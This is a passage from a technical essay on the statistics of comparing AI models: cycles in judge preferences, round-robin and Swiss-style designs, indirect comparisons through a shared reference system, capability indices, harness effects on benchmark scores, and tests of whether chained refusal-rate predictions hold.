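This is possible because ranking against a baseline works only if the better of two models does better against every possible opponent, a condition equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity. The 20 models satisfied only the weak form, which rules out cycles. Some of the movement may be chance, since 805 instructions are too few to reliably separate models of nearly equal strength.

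The same caution applies to the paper's worked example. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, and the judge preferred it 72% of the time. If each instruction counted as one independent vote, the four-point difference would be about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence by itself. The result is also consistent with strong stochastic transitivity and differs only from the size of the gap that Bradley–Terry predicts.

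As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round robin, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley–Terry fit turns all the results into one ranking. They checked this ranking against Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The round robin raised the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% when they agree completely, from 95.0% to 96.4%. Both figures include a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Without that correction, the correlation rose from 81.4% to 85.4%, so correcting for length helped considerably more than the round robin did. The researchers add that human votes may also contain cycles, which would limit how well any single ranking can match them.

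### Whether stronger judges still produce cycles

Both of these judges are old, and later results are mixed. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports outright cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 as judges. The coin-tossing judge's rate would be 25%. The two newer models did worse than GPT-4o, so newer judges are not always more consistent.

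In *TrustJudge* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found contradictions in 11.7% of groups of four answers and 24.3% of groups of five when GPT-4o was the judge. These figures are not comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because a group of four contains four groups of three, a group of five contains ten, and a single contradiction is enough to count the whole group. Larger judge models were more consistent in some cases but not all. Llama-3.1-70B had contradictions in 7.2% of groups of four, fewer than GPT-4o, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had them in 32.4%. But a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters was more consistent than the version with 27 billion.

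Most of these contradictions came from ties. The usual procedure records a tie whenever the judge gives a different verdict after the answers swap places. Wang and colleagues instead add up the judge's probabilities for win, tie and loss over both orders and choose the outcome with the highest total. GPT-4o's contradiction rate for groups of four fell to 2.8%, and its agreement with human-checked verdicts rose from 78.7% to 81.5%. Both improvements are partly automatic, because a method that declares fewer ties has fewer that can cause contradictions, and the agreement measure counts a tie as wrong wherever the human-checked verdict has a winner.

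*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, September 2026) reports results for six small judges, including the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4. The judges compared school texts and student essays in both orders. None produced an outright cycle, but contradictions made of two ties and a win were common, at 3.6% to 29.3% of groups of three.

So the answer depends on what counts as a cycle. Outright cycles nearly disappear when the evaluator balances the order of the answers and allows ties, but contradictions among near-ties persist. None of these papers reports how often either kind occurs with the largest models of 2026 as judges, though indirect evidence suggests that these judges would do better. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), stronger judges declared fewer ties, and the score for verdicts that changed with answer order was 12.6 for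 Gemini-3.5-Flash on Chinese, against 51.4 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Ties and order effects are the two main sources of contradictions, but even a perfect judge would produce the cycle in the table of task families.

### How much a contradiction matters

Brocai and Becker argue that evaluators worry too much about contradictions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversed verdicts are expected between nearly equal systems and barely affect the ranking, but a reversed verdict between systems that are far apart is strong evidence of a bad judge. In their data, a judge's consistency on far-apart pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well it reproduced the human ranking. The judge's overall rate of contradictions correlated with the same measure at −0.61, which was not statistically significant with only 12 data points.

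I find this argument convincing for a long list of systems of varied quality, but less so for a buyer, who usually needs a chained comparison to choose between two good systems, and those tend to be close in quality. The argument also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so it doesn't cover systems with different specialities, which can form real cycles where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Several groups try to remove the contradictions instead. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discards the examples that create cycles from the data used to train AI judges. Judges trained on the remaining examples were 13.8% less non-transitive. Human annotators agreed with one another on only 34.4% of the discarded examples, compared with 52.6% of the others, which suggests that many of the cycles came from pairs with no clear winner. One of the trained judges started from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,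 according to an earlier version of the paper (2025), so the result may not carry over to large models.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) merges the preferences of several small judges into one network, then removes all its cycles. On ten benchmarks, small judges such as Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B together outperformed the much larger Qwen2-72B. But the method removes real cycles along with accidental ones, so its output looks consistent even when the underlying preferences are not.

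*Who can we trust?* (2026) keeps the Bradley–Terry model but gives each judge a reliability number, learned without human labels. In a test on news summaries with eight small judges, this number had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely each judge produced cycles. The combined ranking correlated with human scores at 50.5%, compared with 49.4% when all judges had equal weight. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 50.4% alone, so the main benefit is that users don't need to know in advance which judge is best.

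The study also reports an average cycle rate of 44% for one quality of chat replies, which is higher than should be possible. Each conversation has six candidate replies, which form 20 groups of three, and at most 8 of those groups (40%) can be cycles. The count probably also includes contradictions caused by answer order, so it is weak evidence of how common cycles are.

### Choosing between a baseline, a round robin and a model with cycles

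The cheapest design compares every system with one baseline. The full round robin costs ten times as much for 20 systems. Xu and colleagues also tested a compromise, modelled on the Swiss system in chess, where players meet opponents with similar results. A new model first meets a random opponent. The evaluator then estimates its strength, picks the unplayed opponent closest to that estimate, and repeats. The costs below assume their set-up of 805 instructions and four judge calls per pair of answers:

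| Design | Pairs for 20 systems | Judge calls | Extra pairs for a 21st system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 19 | 61,180 | 1 |
| Swiss-style | 65 | 209,300 | 5 |
| Full round robin | 190 | 611,800 | 20 |

The Swiss-style ranking matched Chatbot Arena's almost as well as the round-robin ranking did, and both did better than the baseline method. But the Swiss-style method concentrates its comparisons on close pairs, where judges contradict themselves most often, so balancing the answer order is especially important with this method.

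A single baseline is enough to sort systems into broad groups. For systems close in strength, the evaluator should at least repeat the ranking with a second baseline and see which positions change. A round robin removes the dependence on one baseline, but the Bradley–Terry fit still places all the systems on a single scale of strength. It would assign the three specialised systems equal strengths and predict a 50% win rate for every pair, although one system in each pair actually wins 67% of the time.

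An evaluator who suspects real cycles can use a model that allows them. Pokharel and colleagues describe the Hodge decomposition, which splits comparison data into a part that fits a ranking and parts that form cycles. With three systems, the evaluator can do this by hand by adding the log-odds around the loop and subtracting a third of the total from each pair. For the specialised systems, each pair contributes 0.69 and the total is 2.08. Subtracting a third of that leaves zero for every pair, so the data contain a cycle and no ranking. For GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the total is only −0.19. Removing it changes the 50%, 68% and 72% to about 52%, 69% and 71%, so a ranking describes these three well.

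This flexibility means giving up the chained inference. The buyer's two win rates determine two log-odds gaps, but any value of the circular part fits the data until X is compared with Z. For 20 systems there are 171 such unknowns beyond the 19 gaps in strength. Assuming that a few traits, such as skill at coding or writing, explain all the cycles reduces the number of unknowns, but estimating those traits requires many completed loops among other systems. For two close finalists, comparing X and Z directly takes less work, since it adds only one pair, or 3,220 judge calls in the set-up above.

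## Estimating a gap through a shared reference system

Win rates measure judges' preferences between chatbots, but the buyer may also want to know how many more tasks X would complete than Z. Suppose one lab ran X and Y on a set of office tasks, and X scored 6 points higher. A second lab ran Y and Z on similar tasks, and Y scored 4 points higher. The simplest estimate adds the two gaps, which puts X 10 points ahead of Z.

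Medical statisticians know this problem well, because companies often test a new drug against a placebo rather than its competitors. Their standard solution, which Bucher and colleagues published in 1997, is to add the two measured gaps, as the buyer would, and then calculate how uncertain the total is. Network meta-analysis extends the method to many treatments linked by a set of trials.

### Adding the gaps and their errors

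The calculation works because Y cancels:

(X − Z) = (X − Y) + (Y − Z)

Each measured gap has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error. Here we assume it is 2 points for both gaps. The two chance errors sometimes add up and sometimes offset each other, so the standard error of the total is less than 2 + 2 = 4 points. To calculate it, we square the two standard errors to get their variances, add these, and take the square root, which gives √(4 + 4) ≈ 2.8 points. The 95% range for X's lead then runs from about 4.5 to 15.5 points.

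A direct comparison with a standard error of 2 would give a range of about 6 to 14. To match that precision through Y, both labs would have to run twice as many tasks, so the indirect route takes four times as much testing in total. Longer chains are less precise, and four links that each have a standard error of 2 give a combined standard error of 4.

The labs need Y because their raw scores may not be comparable. Say X scored 71% and Y 65% in the first lab, while Y scored 70% and Z 66% in the second. Subtracting Z's score from X's gives a lead of only 5 points. But Y did 5 points better in the second lab, which suggests that the tasks there were easier and that Z would have scored about 61% in the first lab, 10 points behind X. *Treatment Comparison in Rheumatoid Arthritis* warns doctors about the same mistake. A drug's raw result in a trial includes the placebo effect and depends on how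 ill the patients were, so doctors can compare drugs from different trials only by each drug's lead over placebo.

This works only if each lab runs Y itself. If the second lab copies Y's 65% from the first lab's report, Y still cancels, but the sum is 71 − 66 again, and no one can tell from it whether the tasks differed.

### What has to be alike in both comparisons

The correction assumes that the easier tasks raised Y and Z by the same 5 points. *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis* gives the general condition for medicine. Trials may differ in things that affect how patients fare, as long as those things don't affect how patients respond to the treatments. The reference treatment must also be the same in both trials.

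For AI systems, this means anything that changes the size of a gap must be alike in both comparisons. That includes the mix of tasks, the harness, the judge, the token budget (how much text the model may read and write) and the effort evaluators put into drawing out each system's ability. If the first lab spends a week improving its prompts for X but runs Y with default settings, it inflates X's lead over Y, and the estimate of X's lead over Z rises by the same amount.

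Whether a shift affects two systems equally also depends on the scale used to measure performance. Suppose X scores 60% and Y scores 50% on hard tasks, and switching to easier tasks multiplies each system's odds of success by four. Y then scores 80% and X about 86%. Both systems' odds rose by the same factor, but X's lead shrank from 10 percentage points to about 6. Adding gaps in percentage points is therefore risky when the two labs' tasks differ much in difficulty, especially if some scores are close to 0% or 100%.

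ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, shows how much a harness can matter. The score reflects how few actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026, the benchmark's makers tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, in two harnesses. Their Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

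| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Treating each effort level as a separate system shows how the harness changes a gap. Maximum effort leads low effort by 45.2 points in the Standard harness and by 0.6 in the Provider Adapter. Suppose someone estimates this gap through high effort, but takes the difference between maximum and high effort from the Provider Adapter (−1.3 points) and the difference between high and low effort from the Standard harness (+37.3). The sum is 36.0 points, which is wrong for both harnesses. Even the order of low effort and no effort depends on the harness.

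News coverage made a simpler version of this mistake. Widely shared reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, a gap of 92 points. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. TNW had itself published the comparison without that caveat. In the Standard harness, Astra leads by 55 points, so the change of harness accounts for the other 37.

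Adding 37 points to Sol's score as well would repair the comparison only if the change of harness helped both models equally, and it probably doesn't. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3%, or 25 points. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI used its own harness and the public games, while Astra's scores come from a restricted set. But the two gains also differ widely in log-odds, at 1.4 for Sol and 3.7 for Astra at maximum effort.

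OpenAI recommends comparing models with these settings on, because its products use them. ARC Prize reports results from both harnesses and considers the Standard one the fair basis for comparing companies. Either choice can support a chain if every link uses it. But with provider features on, each company's models run in a different adapter, so the gap reflects both the model and the adapter.

### Checking the sum against a direct comparison

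Suppose a third lab compares X with Z directly and finds that X leads by 2 points, with a standard error of 2. The estimate through Y was 10, so the two estimates differ by 8 points. The variance of this difference is the sum of the variances of the three measured gaps, 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, which gives a standard error of about 3.5. Dividing 8 by 3.5 gives a z value of 2.3. If the true gap between X and Z equaled the X–Y gap plus the Y–Z gap, chance would produce a disagreement this large only about 2% of the time.

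*A Primer on Network Meta-Analysis for Dental Research* applies the same test to two versions of a gum treatment. In trials against ordinary surgery, the first version came out 1.99 ahead and the second 1.00 ahead, so the first should lead the second by 0.99. In the one trial that compared them directly, the lead was 0.6. The test is whether chance could explain the difference of 0.39.

The test can't identify which of the three comparisons is faulty. *Comparative Effectiveness and Safety of Acupuncture-Related Therapies for Psoriasis Vulgaris* reports a result for each of three comparisons in a loop, but all three have the same p-value, 0.538, because they are a single test. The direct comparison may be the faulty one, even though people tend to trust it, for example if Z's developer ran it in a harness built for Z. *Indirect Comparisons*, a review of how medical researchers use the method,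 cites evidence that the indirect estimate is sometimes less biased than the direct one.

If the two estimates agree, an evaluator can average them, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If the third lab had found a lead of 8 points, the direct estimate would get two thirds of the weight and the indirect estimate one third. The combined lead would be 8.7 points, with a standard error of 1.6, which is smaller than that of either estimate alone. The review advises also reporting the two estimates separately.

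### Why passing the check proves little

With the standard errors above, the two estimates must differ by at least 6.8 points for the test to reject agreement at the 5% level. If a difference between the labs' harnesses shifted the indirect estimate by 5 points, the test would miss it about 70% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the labs would need nearly four times as many tasks in all three comparisons.

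Researchers still treat a passed consistency test as proof of transitivity. *Comparative effects of different exercise modalities on executive function in children* estimates the difference between two types of exercise at −2.12 from direct evidence and −0.26 from indirect evidence. The p-value for the gap between these estimates is 0.146, and the paper concludes that its results show the transitivity assumption "was not broken". But the gap of −1.85 has a 95% range of roughly −4.3 to 0.6, so the data are compatible with both perfect agreement and a disagreement twice as large as the direct estimate.

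The standard errors may also be too small, because evaluators usually calculate them from the number of tasks in one run and leave out how much the gap would change in another reasonable set-up. If gaps typically vary by 3 points between set-ups, each link's variance is 4 + 9 = 13 and the standard error of the sum is 5.1, not 2.8. X's 10-point lead then has a range of about 0 to 20. Mills, Ghement and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons*, found this problem in simulated trials. When results varied substantially between studies, the method's ranges missed the true value too often and its tests often missed real differences. The risk of overestimating an effect was large when one of the two links rested on a single trial, and most links between AI systems rest on a single evaluation.

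In medicine, Song, Xiong and colleagues (2011) applied this check to 112 networks, covering 1,552 trials and 478,775 patients, in *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions*. They detected inconsistency in 14% of the networks, or 12% under a different assumption about how much trials vary. Some of these are probably false alarms, since a test at the 5% level flags about 5% of consistent networks by chance. But the test also misses many real inconsistencies, so the true share could well be higher than 14%. AI evaluations are less standardised than clinical trials, so their gaps are unlikely to be more consistent.

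Inspecting the set-ups cannot replace a statistical test of whether direct and indirect results agree. Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013), in *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate*, concluded that ratings of how similar trials were did not predict well enough where the two kinds of results would disagree. Yet of the 17 medical reviews in *Indirect Comparisons* that had both direct and indirect evidence, only one applied the statistical test, and five more checked for agreement by an unspecified method.

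This check doesn't work for a design that compares every system with one baseline, as AlpacaEval does, because it has no loops and so no direct result to check against. Adding a few direct comparisons between non-baseline systems would create loops.

### Placing every model on one scale

The single scale that Ho and colleagues built from overlapping benchmarks depends on the same assumption. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is:

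score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal. The curve relating scores to capability is the one in the Bradley–Terry model, with the benchmark in place of the opponent and an added slope, α, that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

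Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of the researchers work, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Imagine that X has only a WeirdML score, 59%, and Z has only an ARC-AGI score, 25%. By the formula, X's capability is about 150 and Z's about 140. X should therefore score 72% on ARC-AGI, a lead of 47 points, while Z should score 39% on WeirdML, 20 points behind X. The gap in capability is the same in both cases. (The real index requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes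 a model.)

Here, all the models tested on both benchmarks together serve as Y, because their scores determine how hard each benchmark is relative to the other. If evaluators ran those models in a poor harness on ARC-AGI, the benchmark would look harder than it is. Z, tested in a good harness, would then rank too high on the scale.

### How well the scale has held up

Ho and colleagues found that the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Replacing the S-shaped curve with straight lines made almost no difference, including when they predicted scores held back from the fit. Across 100 runs that each left out a random set of benchmarks, the median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 units on the paper's original scale, compared with 0.55 using all the benchmarks.

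They also compared the scale with an outside measure: the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length. Single benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62%.

These checks support using the scale to track progress over years, but they are weaker evidence about the gap between two particular models, which is what a buyer needs to know. The typical error in a predicted score was about 10 percentage points. If the errors for two models are independent, their variances add as before, so the typical error in the predicted gap between them on one benchmark is about 14 points.

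The evidence for a single underlying ability has a similar weakness. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks from different fields. But Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlation. Models released within a few months of each other may rank quite differently from one benchmark to another.

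### Where a single scale misleads

Specialised models are the clearest problem. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general index with versions of the index based only on benchmarks from one field. Claude's advantage in software engineering has persisted across most generations, while its shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A Claude model with mostly coding scores will therefore look stronger overall than it is, and the general index will understate its ability for a buyer who wants it for coding. The single-field versions help, provided the model has at least two benchmark scores in the field.

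Ho and colleagues also took many of the scores from outside sources, which generally did not use the same harness for every model. Where a model had results from several set-ups, they kept the highest. This favours models that evaluators have tested in more set-ups, since the highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself in a consistent set-up, but Ho and colleagues still list like-for-like scores as future work.

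Near the top of a benchmark, small differences in score correspond to large differences in capability. With ARC-AGI's slope, a rise from 50% to 54% corresponds to less than one point on the index, while a rise from 95% to 99% corresponds to about eight. A few faulty questions could produce or hide the second rise. The post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index, in which the uncertainty of an estimate grows from 0.75 to 4 points when the new model scores 95% on a nearly saturated benchmark.

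The choice of benchmarks affects the result too. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions and answers stay the same. Epoch also refits everything together, so a model's value can change when other models get new scores. Subtracting a value in this month's index from one in last year's is therefore a version of the harness mistake, because the scale may have changed between the two.

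One remedy is to estimate several abilities for each model. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. Together they predict held-out scores much better than a single scale does. Part of that improvement may come from including human test-takers, who fit badly on a single scale because they easily solve some puzzles that AI models fail.

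But only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six for each test-taker, and many combinations of four abilities fit them equally well. Repeated runs of the statistical model gave different answers until its makers assumed that human experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that new releases in an AI model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 of the older or smaller AI models differently on long practical tasks.

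## Testing whether an earlier stage still matters

A loop of comparisons can show whether measured gaps add up, but testing the Markov condition requires results for individual prompts. The auditor's chained prediction is that the bank's app will refuse 62.5% of the prompts refused at the first stage. To decide whether to trust it, the auditor collects the results of all three stages for the same prompts, compares the first stage directly with the last, and then checks whether the first stage still helps to predict the last among prompts with the same middle result.

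### Keep all three results for the same prompts

The company needs a table with one row per prompt, showing the results at A, B and C, the grader, the number of attempts and the source of the prompt. If it saved the per-prompt results from A, it doesn't need the old checkpoint, because it can run the same prompts through the app today. If the chain is about scores of whole models, each row is a model and needs a score at all three stages.

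Separate summaries of the two links can't show whether the condition holds, because data that satisfy it can have exactly the same link percentages as the 400 invented prompts, which violate it.

Survey researchers meet the same problem when they combine two surveys that share some questions but no respondents, a technique called statistical matching. They usually assume that, among people who answered the shared questions the same way, the remaining answers in one survey are unrelated to those in the other. *Statistical matching of non-Gaussian data* (2019) describes this assumption as strong and "not testable". It fails in an example from *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026), where it implies that 21.2% of people have a certain pair of answers, but the observed share is 28.0%.

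### Compare the ends with the chained prediction

The chain predicts that the app will refuse 125, or 62.5%, of the 200 prompts refused at the early stage. In the table it refuses 100, or 50%. The standard error of a 50% rate among 200 prompts is about 3.5 percentage points, so the gap of 12.5 points is about 3.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries.

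This calculation treats 62.5% as exact. If the company had estimated each rate in the chain from a separate sample of 200 prompts, the prediction would have its own error, and the gap would shrink to about 2.7 standard errors.

How many early refusals does the auditor have to run through the app? The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a test that gives false alarms 5% of the time, which are also the defaults of Stata's *power oneproportion*, a command for this kind of calculation. The number is

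n = [1.96 × √(0.625 × 0.375) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)]² / 0.125² ≈ 120

The formula squares the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes about 480 early refusals. The auditor should draw them at random, since an error in the chain may be concentrated in one type of prompt.

### Split the prompts by the middle result

With B held fixed, the 400 prompts give these counts:

| | App refuses, of the early refusals | App refuses, of the other prompts |
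|---|---|---|
| Refused at B | 100 of 150 (67%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Answered at B | 0 of 50 (0%) | 50 of 150 (33%) |

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test combines the two rows into one statistic. The app refuses 75% of all prompts refused at B, so if A made no difference, it should refuse about 112.5 of the 150 early refusals in that row. The overall rate in the other row is 25%, which gives 12.5 of 50. The actual total is 100, which is 25 below the expected 125. Squaring this shortfall and dividing by its variance (about 7.07 from each row) gives 625 / 14.13 ≈ 44. With one degree of freedom, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance only 5% of the time, and a value of 44 or more less than once in a billion.

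The expected total of 125 is the chained prediction, so the stratified test and the direct comparison measure the same gap. The stratified test has a smaller standard error because it uses each prompt's result at B and doesn't count the differences between the two rows as noise. The gap is 6.6 standard errors instead of 3.5. About 70 prompts, half of them early refusals, would be enough to detect a violation this strong.

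Both tests can also miss a failure of the condition when the effects in different rows cancel out. Suppose the app instead refuses 125 of the 150 early refusals and 25 of the 50 others in the first row, while the second row stays the same. The app's refusal rate is then 33 points higher for early refusals than for the others in the first row, and 33 points lower in the second. The condition fails badly in both rows, yet the total is still 125, which matches the chained prediction exactly, and the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic is zero.

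Whether that matters depends on the question. The auditor's overall figure of 62.5% would be correct for this mix of prompts. But someone who applied the chain to prompts that the model refused at the early stage and answered at B would expect the app to refuse 25% of them, when it refuses none. An ordinary chi-squared test on each row detects the effect because it ignores the effect's direction. Each row contributes 22, and the sum of 44 is far above the 5% threshold of 6 for two degrees of freedom. Running both tests takes little effort, and the auditor should always look at each row as well.

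### Choosing a test for the data

Pass/fail results are the simplest case. For scores, long grading scales or a mixture, Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, survey the available tests and their weaknesses. These are the ones an evaluator is most likely to need:

| Data | Test | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
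| Pass/fail or a few grades | Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel | The effect of A has the same direction in every group | Opposite effects that cancel |
| Pass/fail or a few grades | Chi-squared or G², summed over groups | Enough prompts in every cell | Weak effects spread over many groups |
| Scores | Partial correlation | Straight-line relations and bell-shaped scatter | Curved effects, or effects that cancel |
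| Mixed types | Regression of C on B, with A added | The right shape for the relation between B and C | Opposite effects, unless the model includes them |
| Scores, unknown shape | Covariance of residuals | Accurate predictions of A and of C from B | Effects that cancel across values of B |
| Scores, unknown shape, many cases | Conditional mutual information | Cases with similar B behave similarly | Weak effects in small samples |

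Partial correlation is fast and needs few cases, but a value of zero proves independence only for normally distributed data with linear relations. Common tests of partial correlation can also reject independence too often, as Shah and Peters (2018) show in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. This happens, for example, when the scores at A and C both scatter more widely for models with extreme scores at B but are otherwise unrelated, so the true partial correlation is zero.

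The evaluator can also use a regression to predict C from B, then check whether adding A improves the prediction. This works with pass/fail outcomes, scores and extra information such as a prompt's topic. The main risk is assuming the wrong shape for the relationship between B and C. In the earlier example with three safety grades, the app refused 30%, 30% and 90% of the low, medium and high responses, regardless of what happened at A. A regression that scores the grades 0, 1 and 2 and fits a straight line would estimate that an early refusal lowers the app's refusal rate by 11 percentage points, an effect that doesn't exist. Giving each grade its own term removes this error. The evaluator also adds a term that lets the effect of A vary with B, because opposite effects at different values of B could otherwise cancel out. As Averin and colleagues point out, such regressions normally test only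 the average of C, so they can miss an effect of A on how much C varies.

Conditional mutual information measures how much learning A reduces our uncertainty about C when we already know B. It is zero exactly when the Markov condition holds, so it can detect straight, curved or reversed effects. In the 400-prompt table, 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the app's response remain once B is known, and learning A removes 0.12 bits. For pass/fail data, this measure is the G² test statistic in different units. For scores, the usual method estimates it from each case's nearest neighbours and compares the result with estimates from randomly reshuffled data, which is slow and needs many cases.

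Grouping scores into bands and using a table avoids these choices, but the test then applies to the bands rather than the scores. As with the pass/fail labels that replaced the three safety grades, the test can show a violation that the exact scores would not. In small samples, the bands may instead hide weak effects.

### Why continuous scores need an assumption

A useful test for continuous data needs assumptions like those in the table. Shah and Peters prove that if B is continuous and a test keeps its false-alarm rate to at most 5% in every case where the Markov condition holds, then it detects any given violation at most 5% of the time, however much data is collected. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random in one case out of twenty.

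The proof takes data that violate the condition and encodes the value of A in the far decimal places of B. This changes B too little for the test to distinguish the altered data from the original. But B now contains all the information in A, so A can't add anything once B is known, and the condition holds. A test that rejects the condition on the original data would therefore also reject it on the altered data, where rejecting is an error. Any data that violate the condition can be altered this way, so a test that avoids this error in every case can't reliably detect any violation.

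*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case in which two measurements both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third number. The two measurements look strongly related, and the third number looks irrelevant unless someone knows to check that digit.

The obstacle disappears if B has only a few values, because the evaluator can test each group separately, as with refused and answered prompts. But such coarse labels are also the most likely to break the Markov condition. A benchmark score such as 71.4% behaves like a continuous number in practice. Few models have exactly the same score, so the evaluator has to compare models with similar scores and assume that a small difference at B doesn't matter much.

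That assumption is usually reasonable, since no one expects the thirtieth digit of a model's score to encode its safety record. He and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't explain why these tests fail so often in practice, and attribute many false alarms to poor predictions. The tests first predict A from B and C from B, then check whether the two sets of prediction errors are related. If both predictions are poor, both sets of errors still depend on B and therefore move together.

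Shah and Peters designed their own test, the covariance of residuals, with this in mind. The evaluator can use any method to predict the other two results from B, and the predictions need only be moderately good, because the test depends on the product of their errors. This lets the evaluator assess an otherwise obscure statistical assumption by checking how well B predicts each result. However, the test averages over all values of B, so it misses effects that cancel out. Giving some values of B more weight can reveal these effects, but He and colleagues found that choosing weights to make their own related test more sensitive can also produce more false alarms.

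An evaluator should choose the test before seeing the result, based on what is known about the data, and should name the test and its assumptions when reporting a pass. A pass rules out only the kinds of violation that the test can detect.

### Noise in the middle result

A false alarm can also come from error in measuring B. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulate 120 summer days on which both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths rise with the temperature. Sales and deaths correlate at 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduces this to about zero. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, a noisy measure of temperature, leaves a correlation of 0.33, so ice cream sales appear to predict deaths on their own. This false effect was statistically significant in 92% of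 10,000 repetitions.

Larger samples make the error more likely, because they increase the test's power to detect an effect that comes only from the noise. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's settings with 30,000 cases, the false-alarm rate is 76% with a reliability of 0.4 and still 25% with a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists normally consider good.

AI evaluations have this kind of noise whenever a model answers the same prompt differently on different attempts. Suppose the model refuses half of the prompts in 90% of attempts at every stage, and the other half in 10% of attempts, and the evaluators record one attempt per stage. Among the prompts refused at B, the app refuses 89% of those that were also refused at the earlier stage, but only 50% of the others. This gap arises because one attempt at B is a poor measure of the model's tendency to refuse, but it looks like a lasting effect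 of fine-tuning that bypassed reinforcement learning.

A chain built on the single attempts fails, because it predicts that the app will refuse 70% of the early refusals and the true figure is 82%. With ten attempts per prompt at B, the evaluator would nearly always know which half a prompt belonged to, and A would add almost no information. So when the test fails, repeating the middle measurement is an easy first response. If the company has already collected repeated measurements, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the noise along with the relations.

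When both links are positive, noise in B gives A a positive leftover effect, as in the ice cream example. The leftover effect in the 400-prompt table is negative, so noise can't explain why that chain fails, and more attempts at B would not fix it.

### When a pass is weak evidence

Suppose the auditor can test only 40 early refusals, and the app refuses 22 of them, or 55%. The difference from 62.5% is less than one standard error, so it isn't statistically significant. But the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 40% to 70%, so the chain's estimate could be right or more than 20 points too high.

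To claim that the chain works, the auditor should set a tolerance, such as 5 points, and then test for equivalence. The chain passes if the whole 90% range for the gap lies between −5 and +5 points. A 90% range is usual because it allows a 5% risk of error at each end.

This takes more data than finding a large error. If the link strengths are those in the 400-prompt table and the chain is exactly right, the auditor needs about 240 early refusals and 240 other prompts for an 80% chance of passing. If the auditor doesn't have the results at B and treats the prediction as exact, the number of early refusals needed rises to about 800. The tolerance applies to the overall gap, so the auditor still has to check the two rows for opposite effects.

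All these numbers assume that every prompt is an independent case. Often it isn't, for example when a team writes 40 templates and fills each in ten ways. The usual correction, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes from survey sampling, is the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

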